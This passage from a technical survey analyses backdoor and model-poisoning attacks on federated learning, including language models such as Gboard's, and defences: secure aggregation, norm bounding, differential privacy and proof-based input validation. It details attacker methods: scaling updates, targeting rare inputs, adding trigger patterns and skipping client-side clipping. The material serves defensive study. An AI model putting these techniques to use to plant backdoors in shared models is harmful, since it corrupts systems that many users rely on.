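The 2016 version of the protocol guarantees a correct total only if all parties are honest, and its threat models assume that every client follows the rules. The 2017 version also covers clients and servers that actively cheat, and its proofs show that these cheaters can't learn an honest client's input. Bonawitz and colleagues write that guaranteeing a correct result, or any result at all, is much harder when some clients are malicious. Such clients can enter values outside their range, or hand out inconsistent key shares so that the server can't finish. The 2019 paper describes the protocol as secure against an adversary who controls up to a third of the devices, meaning that the honest clients' inputs stay private.

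Later protocols do not necessarily protect against clients that break the protocol. *NFSA* (Zhou, 2026) reduces the communication that secure aggregation needs, but still assumes that clients follow the protocol. The paper acknowledges that a rival scheme with built-in verification gives a better global model when they don't.

### Does it help or hinder the attacker?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither detect an anomalous update nor trace it to the client that sent it. Sun and colleagues also consider manipulated updates even harder to counter under secure aggregation. A server that sees only the sum can't measure each update's norm, take the median of the updates, or exclude the attacker from later rounds.

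Secure aggregation makes the attack easier only if the server would otherwise have inspected the updates. If the server averages whatever it receives, the scaling factor and the resulting model are the same with or without secure aggregation, as long as the total doesn't wrap around. *SAFELearning* (2021), which proposes a way to detect backdoors under secure aggregation, overstates this when it describes encryption as allowing the attacker to submit any erroneous parameters, since a compromised client can do that without encryption. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also argue that inspection would not have protected the server, because an attacker can train an update to look normal. If they are right, secure aggregation spares the attacker some effort but makes less difference to the outcome.

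*Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021), a study of how differences between clients' data affect backdoors, takes the opposite view. An appendix explains that the main experiments leave updates unscaled because scaling "in practice is difficult to achieve" due to privacy protection mechanisms. It cites a paper on differentially private training and the 2017 secure aggregation paper for this, but describes no test of either mechanism. It does report a test of scaling by factors of 5 and 10, which raised backdoor accuracy only slightly and reduced main-task accuracy. Half the clients in each round were malicious in many of the study's experiments, and if that was also true of this test, there was little dilution for scaling to undo.

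The first citation supports the claim better than the second. Differentially private training includes clipping, which defeats scaling if the server or the protocol enforces it. The secure aggregation paper states explicitly that its protocol does not check inputs. Clipping in the client's own software doesn't help, since Zawad and colleagues let their attacker manipulate "any local privacy mechanisms". The appendix adds that the server can recognise scaled updates as outliers, which is true only if the server can see individual updates. Elsewhere the paper states that secure aggregation may interfere with one of the paper's own defences, in which the server retrains each client's model on clean data.

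Some of the disagreement arises because "secure aggregation" is used for two different things. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) expects "secure aggregation rules" to identify boosted updates easily, because they differ statistically from honest ones. *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes secure aggregation as a way of discarding malicious updates. Both mean methods such as robust aggregation, which compare individual updates and filter out or outweigh the suspicious ones. The cryptographic protocol hides the individual updates that those methods need. A reader who confuses the two will conclude that secure aggregation blocks scaling.

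Privacy-preserving aggregation does hinder scaling when the protocol also enforces a norm bound. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *RoFL*, where each client has to prove that its hidden update is within the bound. To test the effect of a bound, they simulated one malicious client that took part in a single round, once the model was accurate. The client scaled its update by 30 on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, and by 100 on CIFAR-10, with 40 per round. Without a bound, the attack implanted the backdoor immediately on both tasks. Bounds of 4.0 for the digits and 5.0 for CIFAR-10 prevented this, even when the attacker knew the bound and used any of three methods designed to work within it.

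## How much does a limit on update size achieve?

Limiting the norm of each update removes almost all of an attacker's gain from scaling. It does not stop an attacker who controls a large share of the clients, or one who spends many rounds planting a backdoor on inputs that honest clients rarely have. The results below assume the server can enforce the limit on every update, which requires extra cryptography under secure aggregation.

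### The clipping formula

With M as the norm bound, clipping replaces an update Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

where ‖Δ‖ is the update's norm. The divisor is 1 for an update within the bound and ‖Δ‖/M for a longer one.

In the running example, 100 clients have equal weights, honest updates have norms near 2, and the attacker multiplies a backdoor update of norm 2 by 100, giving it a norm of 200. Clipping to a bound of 3 divides that update by 200/3, or about 67, which reduces its norm to 3. Averaging then divides it by 100, so it moves the global model by 0.03, which is 1.5% of the move of 2 that replacement needs. The honest updates are already below the bound, so clipping leaves them unchanged.

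| Scaling factor | Norm sent | Move without a bound | Move with a bound of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 0.03 |

This attacker gains nothing by scaling by more than 1.5. In general, the largest useful factor is the bound M divided by the norm of the unscaled update, so an attacker can scale further when the backdoor needs only a small change to the model. The "pasta from Astoria" update of Bagdasaryan and colleagues had a norm of about 0.67 before scaling. A bound of 3 would have allowed a factor of about 4.5, but the attacker used 80.

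### Rejecting or clipping

A server can also reject any update that exceeds the bound. An attacker who exceeds it then contributes nothing, whereas clipping would still let through an update of norm M. Sun and colleagues mention that a server could choose the bound at random to make attackers more likely to exceed it, but they assume that the attacker knows the bound and always stays within it. Rejecting and clipping let through the same malicious updates from such an attacker.

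The bound M doesn't have to be secret, because knowing it does not help anyone exceed it. If m of the n clients in a round are malicious and all clients have equal weights, the malicious ones can together move the model by at most m·M/n, whatever vectors they send. An attacker who knows M can only look for the most useful update within that bound.

The choice between clipping and rejection matters more for honest clients. Clipping shortens a long honest update but keeps its direction, while rejection discards the whole update. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured how many honest updates were rejected in a simulation where ten oilfield sites trained a shared detector of network attacks. The servers set the bound as a multiple of the norm of a reference update, which they computed on a small clean dataset. With a multiple of 1.5 and no attackers, they rejected 43.5%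 of honest updates. They accepted 82% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical traffic, but only 34% from the third with the most unusual traffic. With a multiple of 3.5, they rejected 0.9% of honest updates.

Rejecting honest updates also gives the remaining clients more influence. If the server in the running example rejected 43 of the 99 honest updates, a malicious update of norm 3 would move the model by 3/57, or about 0.05, instead of 0.03.

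### A bound of 3 on handwritten digits

In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested update-size bounds of 3, 5 and 10 on the digit task described earlier, in which the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. One malicious client took part in every round and trained its update to fit within the bound after scaling.

Limiting the norm of each update to 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, although adding a little random noise after clipping helped. Most honest updates had norms below 2, so the limit that worked was about one and a half times that level.

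With 30 clients of roughly equal weight, a bound of 3 lets one attacker move the model by about 0.1 per round. Moves of that size could add up over many rounds, but in this experiment honest clients' correctly labelled 7s worked against the backdoor. The attack also became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50, because the model had more to learn and honest clients had more examples to correct it with.

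Sun and colleagues concluded that norm bounding "may be a valid defense for current backdoor attacks". They warned that an attacker might find a better update within the bound, or a better plan for attacking over several rounds.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the choice of target can matter more than the size of the update. Its attacks target edge cases, which are inputs that the model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever occur in the training or test data. Formally, every input in the attacker's set has probability at most p, for some small p. These inputs are called tail targets because they lie in the tail of the data distribution.

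For CIFAR-10, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset does not contain, as trucks. For handwritten digits, the attacker labelled 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s. For a tweet-sentiment model, the attacker labelled favourable tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Wang and colleagues point out that such a backdoor would affect few people, but those people might all belong to one small group, such as users with an uncommon style of handwriting.

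The attacker took part in one round in ten, and the server clipped updates to a norm of 2 for the images and digits and 1.5 for the tweets. Attacks that kept within the bound succeeded on all three tasks. Even plain data poisoning, with no scaling or change to the training procedure, worked against clipping. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker planted the backdoor a little at a time, which clipping slowed but did not prevent.

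The digit task can be roughly compared with the 2019 experiment because both had 30 clients per round. With all clients weighted equally, the 2019 attacker could move the model by up to 0.1 in every round under the bound of 3, or 1.0 over ten rounds, but the attack failed. The later attack succeeded even though its attacker could move the model by only 2/30, or about 0.07, over ten rounds, a fifteenth as much. The results probably differed because of the data honest clients held. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack became weaker but still worked fairly well. It weakened further when honest clients held 90% of them.

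Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor was easier to plant in larger networks, which have more spare capacity. A smaller network made the attack harder but reduced main-task accuracy.

They also proved that a backdoor can require very little change to a model. The proof starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Suppose the attacker has k target inputs, and altering each by at most ε (epsilon, here a distance and not a privacy measure) would produce the label the attacker wants. Then there is a change to a single layer of the network that produces those labels on the unaltered inputs and leaves the output on all the other data as it was. The norm of this change is at most

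ε·√k / ρ

where ρ (rho) is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's responses to the data. It is close to zero when the layer responds to some inputs in nearly the same way. A backdoor can therefore be small if the attacker has few targets and the network already tells them apart from ordinary data. The proof requires a fully connected network with a layer at least as wide as the number of data points, so the formula gives no usable figure for most real models. It does help explain why a bound loose enough for honest updates may be loose enough for a backdoor.

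### One round or many

The 2019 and 2020 results seem to contradict each other because the two papers tested different targets. Lycklama and colleagues tested both common and tail targets under the same conditions, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The common targets were ordinary 7s and green cars, and the tail targets were European-style 7s and the Southwest planes. They also compared an attacker who takes part in one round with one who takes part in every round.

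| Attack under a suitable norm bound | Common target | Tail target |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious client, one round | Fails | Fails |
| One malicious client, every round | Backdoor accuracy stays below 10% | Backdoor accuracy reaches 50% after 75 rounds (digits) or 500 rounds (CIFAR-10) |

Without a limit on update size, the attacker who took part in every round kept backdoor accuracy on the common targets above 95% for digits and 80% for CIFAR-10. Fixed limits of 1.0 and 5.0 prevented this and barely reduced main-task accuracy.

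An attacker with a single turn has to scale its update because an unscaled one barely moves the model. The bound therefore defeats single-round attacks on both kinds of target. An attacker with many turns doesn't need to scale as long as honest training doesn't remove the backdoor between turns. Lycklama and colleagues found that after a single attack on the digit model, honest clients almost completely removed the common backdoor within a few rounds, while the tail backdoor lasted at least 200 rounds.

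As an extreme case, Lycklama and colleagues used images of random noise as targets. An attacker who took part in every round, with updates kept within the bound, got the model to memorise them almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. Data poisoning alone did about as well on the noise, and reached at least half the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning on the two tail targets. They conclude that these attacks exploit the model's ability to learn from rare examples, rather than the averaging rule. A bound tight enough to stop the attacks would also keep the model from learning from honest clients with unusual data.

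An attacker can also turn a common target into a rare one by adding a small pixel pattern to it. When Lycklama and colleagues did this, attacks that had failed under the bound began to work. Backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85% on the digits and 25% on CIFAR-10. Honest clients have no pictures with that pattern, so their updates don't correct what the model learns about it.

Results from November 2026 mostly agree. Lian and colleagues simulated 100 clients, four of them malicious, with ten selected at random in each round. The malicious clients trained on pictures with a trigger of four short bars in one corner and did not scale their updates. The server clipped every update and added a little noise. After 200 rounds, backdoor accuracy was 71% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 0.4% on the MNIST digits. The defence therefore failed on two of the three datasets, though the MNIST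 result shows that a trigger does not guarantee success when update size is limited.

### More malicious clients

Together, m malicious clients can move the model by m·M/n per round, so their influence grows in proportion to their number. Lycklama and colleagues tested how many malicious clients it takes to plant a common backdoor when update size is bounded. On the digits, backdoor accuracy was close to zero with up to 2 malicious clients among the 30 in each round, and above 50% with 8. On CIFAR-10, it was low with 2 malicious clients out of 40 and above 50% with 20.

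Manipulating updates made less difference as the malicious share grew. Data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of the strongest model-poisoning attack on both tasks. So under a suitable bound, an attacker gains little by breaking into a client's software instead of feeding it bad data. Controlling more clients is still worthwhile, since Lian and colleagues found that going from one malicious client to four raised backdoor accuracy in every configuration they tried in undefended runs.

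In a federation of ten organisations, one or two malicious members are a large share of the total. Aljumaily and colleagues made two of their ten oilfield sites malicious. The backdoor was meant to make the detector classify network attacks as normal traffic whenever a trigger was present. Without scaling, the backdoor worked on nearly every attack that contained the trigger, whether or not the servers clipped updates to the norm of their reference update.

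When the two sites scaled their updates by 3, backdoor accuracy was about 0.90 under the loose bound of 3.5 times the reference norm. In the full system, which also checks each update's direction, clipping reduced backdoor accuracy from 0.87 to 0.05. Aljumaily and colleagues attribute this drop to clipping. But the unscaled backdoor survived the same clipping, and clipping makes two updates identical if they point the same way and both exceed the clipping bound. More likely, the servers rejected many of the scaled updates outright. The typical honest update had 1.2 times the reference norm, and tripling that gives 3.6, just over the limit of 3.5. Clipping would then have weakened the few scaled updates that got through. In this federation, the attackers did better without scaling.

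### Choosing the bound

A suitable bound is slightly above the norms of honest updates. A much higher bound lets the attacker scale up its update. Lycklama and colleagues tried three attack methods on common targets, and all three failed under suitable bounds. The methods gave different results when the bound was as loose as 10 for the digits or 30 for CIFAR-10. If the bound is too low, honest clients lose much of each update and the model learns more slowly, which happened at 0.1 for the digits and 1.0 for CIFAR-10.

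No single bound suits every system, because update norms depend on the model, the training settings and the clients' data. Norms also shrink as the model converges. If honest norms in the running example fell from 2 to 0.5 and the bound stayed at 3, a malicious update could be six times as long as an honest one. A fixed bound therefore becomes looser as the model converges, which is also when honest updates stop interfering with the attacker's.

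Lycklama and colleagues recommend recalculating the bound on update size each round from the clients' current norms. The bound can't be based on the mean, because one client can raise the mean at will. If five updates have norms of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 200, the mean is 41.5, but the median is 2.0. The median stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

The bound is the median multiplied by a constant, which they set to 1.5. In this example, that gives the bound of 3 used throughout this section. In their tests, the rule stopped the attack on common targets without slowing training on the main task. They expected a multiplier of 1 to slow training drastically, because it would affect about half of all updates. The norm-bounding baseline in *SABRE-FL* (2025) nevertheless clips at the median. The best multiplier must still be found by experiment, but it depends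 less on the model than a fixed bound does.

On the digits, the median-based bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86, so the median norm was between 0.16 and 0.57. The fixed bound of 4.0 that had stopped the single-round attack was at least seven times the median, so even a loose bound can stop an attacker who participates in only one round. On CIFAR-10, the median-based bound stayed between 1.96 and 2.81.

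Secure aggregation hides the norms from which the server would calculate the median. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report their norms, since a norm reveals little about a client's data. The server doesn't have to verify these reports, because a minority of false ones cannot move the median far, but it must verify that each update is within the resulting bound.

### What share of clients could an attacker control?

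According to Lycklama and colleagues, an attacker must control more than 1% of clients to take part in every round, which they consider unlikely in a large deployment. The Japanese keyboard model described earlier had 35.5 million phones available, so 1% would be 355,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker would pay about $25 per phone, so buying that many would cost nearly $9 million, not including the work of breaking into them and keeping the malicious software up to date.

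Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding with the shares of compromised clients they consider realistic, up to 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The attacks were untargeted, and the attacker knew the bound. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on all three datasets. In a longer test, with 5,000 rounds of model poisoning by 0.1% of clients, the loss stayed below 5%. Accuracy did not fall in this longer test under two more elaborate rules, Multi-Krum (which averages several of the updates closest to their neighbours) and the trimmed mean (which drops the extreme values of each parameter).

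They still favour norm bounding because it takes about as much computation as plain averaging, whereas Multi-Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, norm bounding and plain averaging both reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for Krum.

These results depend on only a small share of participants being malicious. In the oilfield simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues also tested an untargeted attack that stayed just inside the norm bound. Macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights every class equally, was 0.71 without an attack. With two of the ten sites malicious, it fell to about 0.39 under plain averaging and 0.40 with the norm bound alone. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in federations of organisations, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run company and stay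 there, but a norm bound offers little protection if that happens.

If the server selects clients at random, malicious clients who send updates of norm M move the model each round by an average of at most M times their share of all clients, however many clients the server selects. In a large deployment where that share is 0.01%, the running example's bound of 3 limits the average to 0.0003 per round. Over the 3,000 rounds of the Japanese keyboard model, this would add up to at most 0.9, less than half of what replacement needs, even if honest training undid none of it. The attacker who took part in every round of the digit experiments had a share over 300 times as large.

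The estimate is less reassuring for tail targets, where data poisoning works nearly as well as model poisoning and the higher share of 0.1% applies. Unscaled updates of norm 2 would move the model by an average of 0.002 per round, or 6 over the whole run, which is three times the distance to the attacker's model. Clipping at 3 would leave these updates unchanged, so the outcome would depend on how much of this movement honest training reverses. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker who took part in only one round in a hundred could plant a tail backdoor if training went on long enough. With ten clients per round, as in most of their tasks, that attacker supplied 0.1% of all updates.

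## What does differentially private training add to the limit?

Differentially private training adds random noise to the total of the clipped updates. The noise lets the server bound how much any one client can change the probability of an outcome, including a backdoor in the model. The bound is useful only when the privacy setting is strict and very few clients are malicious. In experiments, clipping provides most of the protection, but a malicious client can skip clipping that runs on its own device.

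### One private round

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, set out the usual procedure. The server clips each update to a norm bound M, adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, and divides by n, the number of clients in the round:

w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/n) · (Σ clip(Δₖ) + noise)

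The noise in each entry has mean zero and standard deviation σM, where σ is the noise multiplier. All clients have equal weight, because a client with more weight could move the average by more than M/n. Before the noise is added, m malicious clients can move the average by at most mM/n, the same limit as with clipping alone.

The Gaussian noise in the average has a standard deviation of σM/n in every direction, while one client contributes at most M/n. With σ = 7, one client can therefore shift the average by at most a seventh of a standard deviation per round. Over T rounds, contributions in the same direction add up to T times the size, while the standard deviation of independent noise grows only by a factor of √T. A client that contributed the maximum in the same direction every round would match the standard deviation of the accumulated noise after 49 rounds. A privacy guarantee therefore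 has to account for how often each client takes part.

The server also needs a way to choose the bound M without looking at individual norms. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had each phone report one bit showing whether its update was within the current bound. The server added noise to the count of updates within the bound and used the result to adjust the bound towards the median norm. For the British English model, the bound settled near 5, and the team could then fix it at that value.

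### From privacy to robustness

A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the level of clients if, for any two sets of clients that differ by one client, and for any set E of possible final models,

Pr[model in E, with the client] ≤ e^ε · Pr[model in E, without the client] + δ

The inequality must also hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. The probabilities come from the noise and any other randomness in training. A small ε means one client makes little difference, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the ε bound fails.

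This means that nobody can learn much from the model about whether a particular client took part. The same guarantee also limits backdoors. If training without the malicious client has probability p of producing a model with a backdoor accuracy above, say, 50%, then training with that client has probability at most e^ε·p + δ of producing one, whatever the client sends, as long as the server clips it. The probability p isn't zero, because a model can make the attacker's chosen mistake by accident, especially on rare inputs.

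Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had trained more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At the lowest ε, e^ε is about 2.7, so a 1% chance of a backdoor rises to at most 2.7%. At the highest, e^ε is about 880,000. The bound gives no useful limit in practice there, because it exceeds 100% unless the original chance is below about one in 880,000.

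The factor of 2.7 compares a malicious client with an absent one, but a compromised phone might otherwise have sent an honest update. Replacing that update with a malicious one counts as a removal plus an addition. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, note that this doubles the privacy parameter. At ε = 0.994, doubling raises the factor to 7.3.

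Much of the variation in ε comes from how often phones took part. Xu and colleagues trained all their models with a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. The next-word model for Portugal had an ε of 13.69. It drew on an estimated 830,000 phones, each of which could take part up to eight times. One US English model had an ε of 4.49. It drew on about 13 million phones, none of which took part more than twice. Even an ε of 4.49 allows one client to multiply the probability of a backdoor by up to 89.

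### Several malicious clients

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If one client can multiply a probability by e^ε, then k clients can multiply it by e^(kε), and δ grows as well:

Pr[backdoor with k clients] ≤ e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The table applies this to the strictest Gboard setting, ε = 0.994, with a 0.1% chance that the backdoor would arise anyway.

| Malicious clients | Largest factor | Bound on the probability of a backdoor |
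|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.73% |
| 5 | 144 | 14% |
| 7 | about 1,050 | none |
| 10 | about 20,700 | none |

Xu and colleagues estimated that their tasks had between 0.8 million and 16.6 million phones available. At the 0.01% share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the realistic maximum, an attacker would control 80 to 1,660 phones. Even in the strictest setting, the guarantee gives no useful bound against a group of that size. The limit from clipping, mM/n, grows only in proportion to the number of malicious clients, so it remains informative for groups far larger than the size at which the probability bound passes 100%.

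### Certifying a prediction

Xie and colleagues used the guarantee to certify individual predictions. Suppose that, averaged over many training runs without an attacker, the model gives its top class for some input a confidence of F₁ and the runner-up a confidence of F₂. No group of fewer than K malicious clients can then change the top class, where

K = (1/2ε) · ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

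The 2 is there because each malicious client can lower the top confidence and raise the runner-up's, both by a factor of up to e^ε. With ε = 0.63, δ = 0.0029 and confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, K is 3.4, so the prediction is safe from up to three malicious clients. Confidences of 1 and 0 would raise K only to about 4.5, because δ caps it.

Those values of ε and δ come from their best result, which was for telling handwritten 0s from 1s with 200 clients, 20 of them in each round. The model was 97% accurate, and the certificates covered up to about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total. Stricter privacy settings gave smaller certificates because the extra noise made the model less confident, and looser settings did so because a larger ε directly shrinks K. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and for tweet sentiment, the best values of ε were about 0.15 and 0.22, well below that of any Gboard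 model.

The certificate applies to the average prediction over many training runs, not to one released model. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate these averages, and each extra run on the same data weakens the privacy guarantee. They calculated their results on clean test images. The theorem also covers images with a trigger, but only if the unattacked model classifies them confidently. A model is likely to be less confident on the rare inputs that make up tail targets, so the certificates are probably weakest for the backdoors that survive clipping best.

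The second certificate limits how far malicious clients can reduce the attack's loss, which is lower the closer the model comes to doing what the attacker wants. If δ is negligible, k malicious clients can reduce this loss by a factor of at most e^(kε), so cutting it to a tenth takes at least ln(10)/ε clients. That is four clients at ε = 0.63, but at ε = 13.69 the bound doesn't rule out a single client doing it. This certificate always improves as privacy becomes stricter, because it doesn't depend on how confident the model is.

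CRFL (2021), an earlier certified defence, works on the aggregated model instead of the updates. According to Xie and colleagues, it clips the model's parameters and adds noise to them, which a server can do without seeing any individual update. However, clipping the aggregated model does not limit each client to an equal share of it.

### How private training performs against attacks

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack against clipping and noise on a word-prediction task with 1,000 clients per round. Their attacker knew the clipping bound, because the server sends it to every client, and kept its updates within it. They measured backdoor accuracy after a single round. The attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the round's clients (5%), whereas one client was enough without a defence.

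The limit mM/n helps explain that number. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the noise, they used a bound of 15. With that bound, 50 clients can move a plain average by 0.75, just above the 0.67 needed to install the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor in one round. A single client could move it by only 0.015. They call 5% a realistic threat, but if 0.01% of all phones were malicious, most rounds of 1,000 clients would include none of them, and practically no round would include 50.

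The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, because the attacker depends on sending a long update. At the clipping bound of 15, five of the ten trigger sentences dropped out of the test because their updates were too long. With noise at a level of 0.1, backdoor accuracy was still 25%. Settings strict enough to defeat the attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

At a bound of 5, Sun and colleagues chose the amount of noise to stop attacks rather than to protect privacy, and called the result "weak" differential privacy. The noise reduced main-task accuracy only slightly. Their text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise in each parameter, but a figure label gives it as the standard deviation. If they added the noise to the average of 30 updates, a variance of 0.025 implies a noise multiplier of about 0.95, and a standard deviation of 0.025 implies 0.15. Gboard's noise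 multiplier was 7.

A small noise multiplier can leave almost no formal privacy guarantee. When Kairouz and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model on Stack Overflow posts, with 1,000 clients per round, a multiplier of about 0.5 gave an ε of around 10, and lowering it to 0.3 raised ε to around 234.

The broadest comparison comes from Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. In the central variant, the server adds noise to the total. In the local variant, each client adds noise while it trains. One test used handwritten digits from 2,400 clients, with 24 in each round. One of the 24 was always malicious, and it taught the model to read any digit with one altered pixel as a 0. These are the results after 300 rounds:

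| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm bound of 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Norm bound of 5 and weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Norm bound of 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Central, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Local, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both variants defend better than norm bounding. The table supports this only against the looser bound of 5. A bound of 3 without noise did about as well as central privacy at ε = 3 and preserved far more main-task accuracy. On CIFAR-10, central privacy at ε = 6 left backdoor accuracy at 48%, while a norm bound of 10 alone reduced it to 26%. Extra noise is unlikely to help an attacker that much, so the private runs probably used a looser clipping bound.

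In a tweet-sentiment test, central differential privacy reduced backdoor accuracy from 95% to 15%, but it also reduced main-task accuracy from about 80% to 55%, which is barely better than guessing at random between positive and negative.

The measured protection is also much stronger than the formal guarantee. A guarantee of ε = 3 allows one client to multiply the probability of a backdoor by 20. The calculation of ε also assumes that the server selects clients at random, but the experiment put an attacker in every round. In another test, all 100 clients took part in each round and ten were malicious. A guarantee of ε = 3 is not useful against ten clients, but private training still reduced backdoor accuracy from 67% to 20%. Main-task accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

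Unlike norm bounding, noise protects privacy. Naseri and colleagues tested an attack in which one of four participants tried to tell whether a given image was in the others' training data. The attack was right 75% of the time without a defence, 74% with norm bounding and 52% with central differential privacy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy falls less in very large deployments. The noise in the average is proportional to σ/n, so 500 clients with a noise multiplier of 0.54 produce about as much noise as 6,500 clients with a multiplier of 7. Xu and colleagues compared these two settings on several keyboard tasks and found that accuracy was similar or slightly better with the larger rounds, even though the larger multiplier gives much stronger privacy. Their private US English models did about as well with users as the earlier non-private model. A federation of ten hospitals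 has too few clients to reduce the noise this way.

### Protecting a record or a client

A differential privacy guarantee can cover one client's entire contribution or just one training example. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, explains that the keyboard team chose the stronger, client-level guarantee because each user supplies many examples. The guarantee applies per device rather than per person, so someone with two phones counts as two clients.

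Naseri and colleagues' local variant protects individual examples by having each client clip the gradient from every training example and add noise at every training step. This limits the effect of one poisoned example, but a malicious client can poison all of its examples. By the group formula, 100 poisoned examples with an ε of only 0.1 each can multiply the probability of a backdoor by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

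Scaling avoids example-level protection altogether, because the client multiplies the update after the clipping and noise. Xie and colleagues extend their certificates to individual examples, but there they assume that attackers follow the training procedure and change only their data. They consider this realistic where clients run a fixed program. The assumption fits data poisoning but excludes model poisoning, and therefore scaling.

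Naseri and colleagues also tested attackers who skipped local differential privacy while honest clients applied it. Backdoor accuracy was then higher than with no defence, probably because noise weakened the honest updates that would otherwise have counteracted the backdoor, while the malicious updates kept their full strength. When all 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, applied it on the digit task, backdoor accuracy fell from 97% to 35%.

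### Who clips and who adds the noise

For their client-level results, Xie and colleagues assume that a trusted server clips every update and adds the noise. Their attackers multiplied updates by 50, but clipping still held those updates to the bound. Other descriptions are less clear about who clips. Naseri and colleagues say in their text that the server does, but their pseudocode puts the clipping in the routine that runs on the client.

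For Gboard, the phone clips its update and the server adds the noise. Xu and colleagues place the clipping in the client's routine both with and without secure aggregation. Without secure aggregation, a server that receives individual updates could clip them again, although the published algorithm includes no such step. With secure aggregation, which they used for one US English and one Spanish model, the server has no access to individual updates and so cannot clip them.

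Xu and colleagues' privacy statement covers only "well-behaved clients", those that follow the algorithm, including its limit on how often they take part. A timer on the phone enforces that limit, so a compromised phone could ignore it too. They point out that a misbehaving client does not weaken the guarantee for anyone else. That is enough for privacy, since the honest users are the ones who need protection. But the robustness bound compares training with and without the malicious client, and the guarantee doesn't cover that client.

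The noise does little to stop a client that skips the clipping. Suppose a phone multiplies an update of norm 5 by 6,500, the number of clients in the round. This moves the average by 5 in the attacker's direction, while one round's noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 7 × 5 / 6,500, or about 0.005. The arithmetic of secure aggregation would not stop the update either, because Xu and colleagues chose a modulus large enough to fit it. They put the chance of honest updates wrapping around below 2 in 10²⁷.

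According to the white paper, Google also guards against modified clients by having phones send an attestation token, which the server uses to check the client's integrity and keep out botnets. This makes it harder to take part with altered software, but the token doesn't show whether the client's update is within the bound.

In distributed differential privacy, the clients add the noise jointly, so they don't have to trust the server to add it. In the version by Kairouz and colleagues, each client clips its update, rotates it at random, rounds it to integers and adds a little noise before secure aggregation. One client's noise is too weak to protect its update, but the server sees only the total, where the noise from n clients has √n times the standard deviation of one client's noise. With enough bits per entry, this method matched the accuracy of adding the noise centrally. Google has used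 distributed differential privacy for Android's smart text selection, but Daly and colleagues write that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee.

The privacy theorem of Kairouz and colleagues includes only the noise from honest clients. If a tenth of the clients leave out their noise, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by about 5%, so honest clients lose little privacy. Leaving out the clipping matters far more for robustness than leaving out the noise.

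## How can a server enforce a limit on updates it cannot see?

A server can enforce a norm bound on hidden updates by making every client prove that its update is within the bound. The proof reveals nothing else about the update, and the server leaves out clients whose proofs fail. Even a malicious client running altered software cannot produce a valid proof for an oversized update. This technique, called input validation, restores the limit that clipping places on each client's influence. The main obstacle is the work of producing the proof, because an update can have millions of entries and the client may be a phone.

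### Committing to an update

A client first has to fix which update it is making a claim about. It does this with a commitment, a short piece of data that ties the client to a value without revealing it. In the widely used Pedersen commitment, the client chooses a random number r and publishes

C = g^v · h^r

where v is the value, and g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover exponents. The random r hides v completely. The client can't later pretend that C contained a different value, because it would first have to work out which power of g equals h.

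Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. A client can also commit to a whole vector at once by using a different g for each entry. For the update (3, −1, 2), the commitment is g₁³ · g₂⁻¹ · g₃² · h^r. This is a single group element of about 256 bits, and it would be the same size for a million entries.

### The four-square proof

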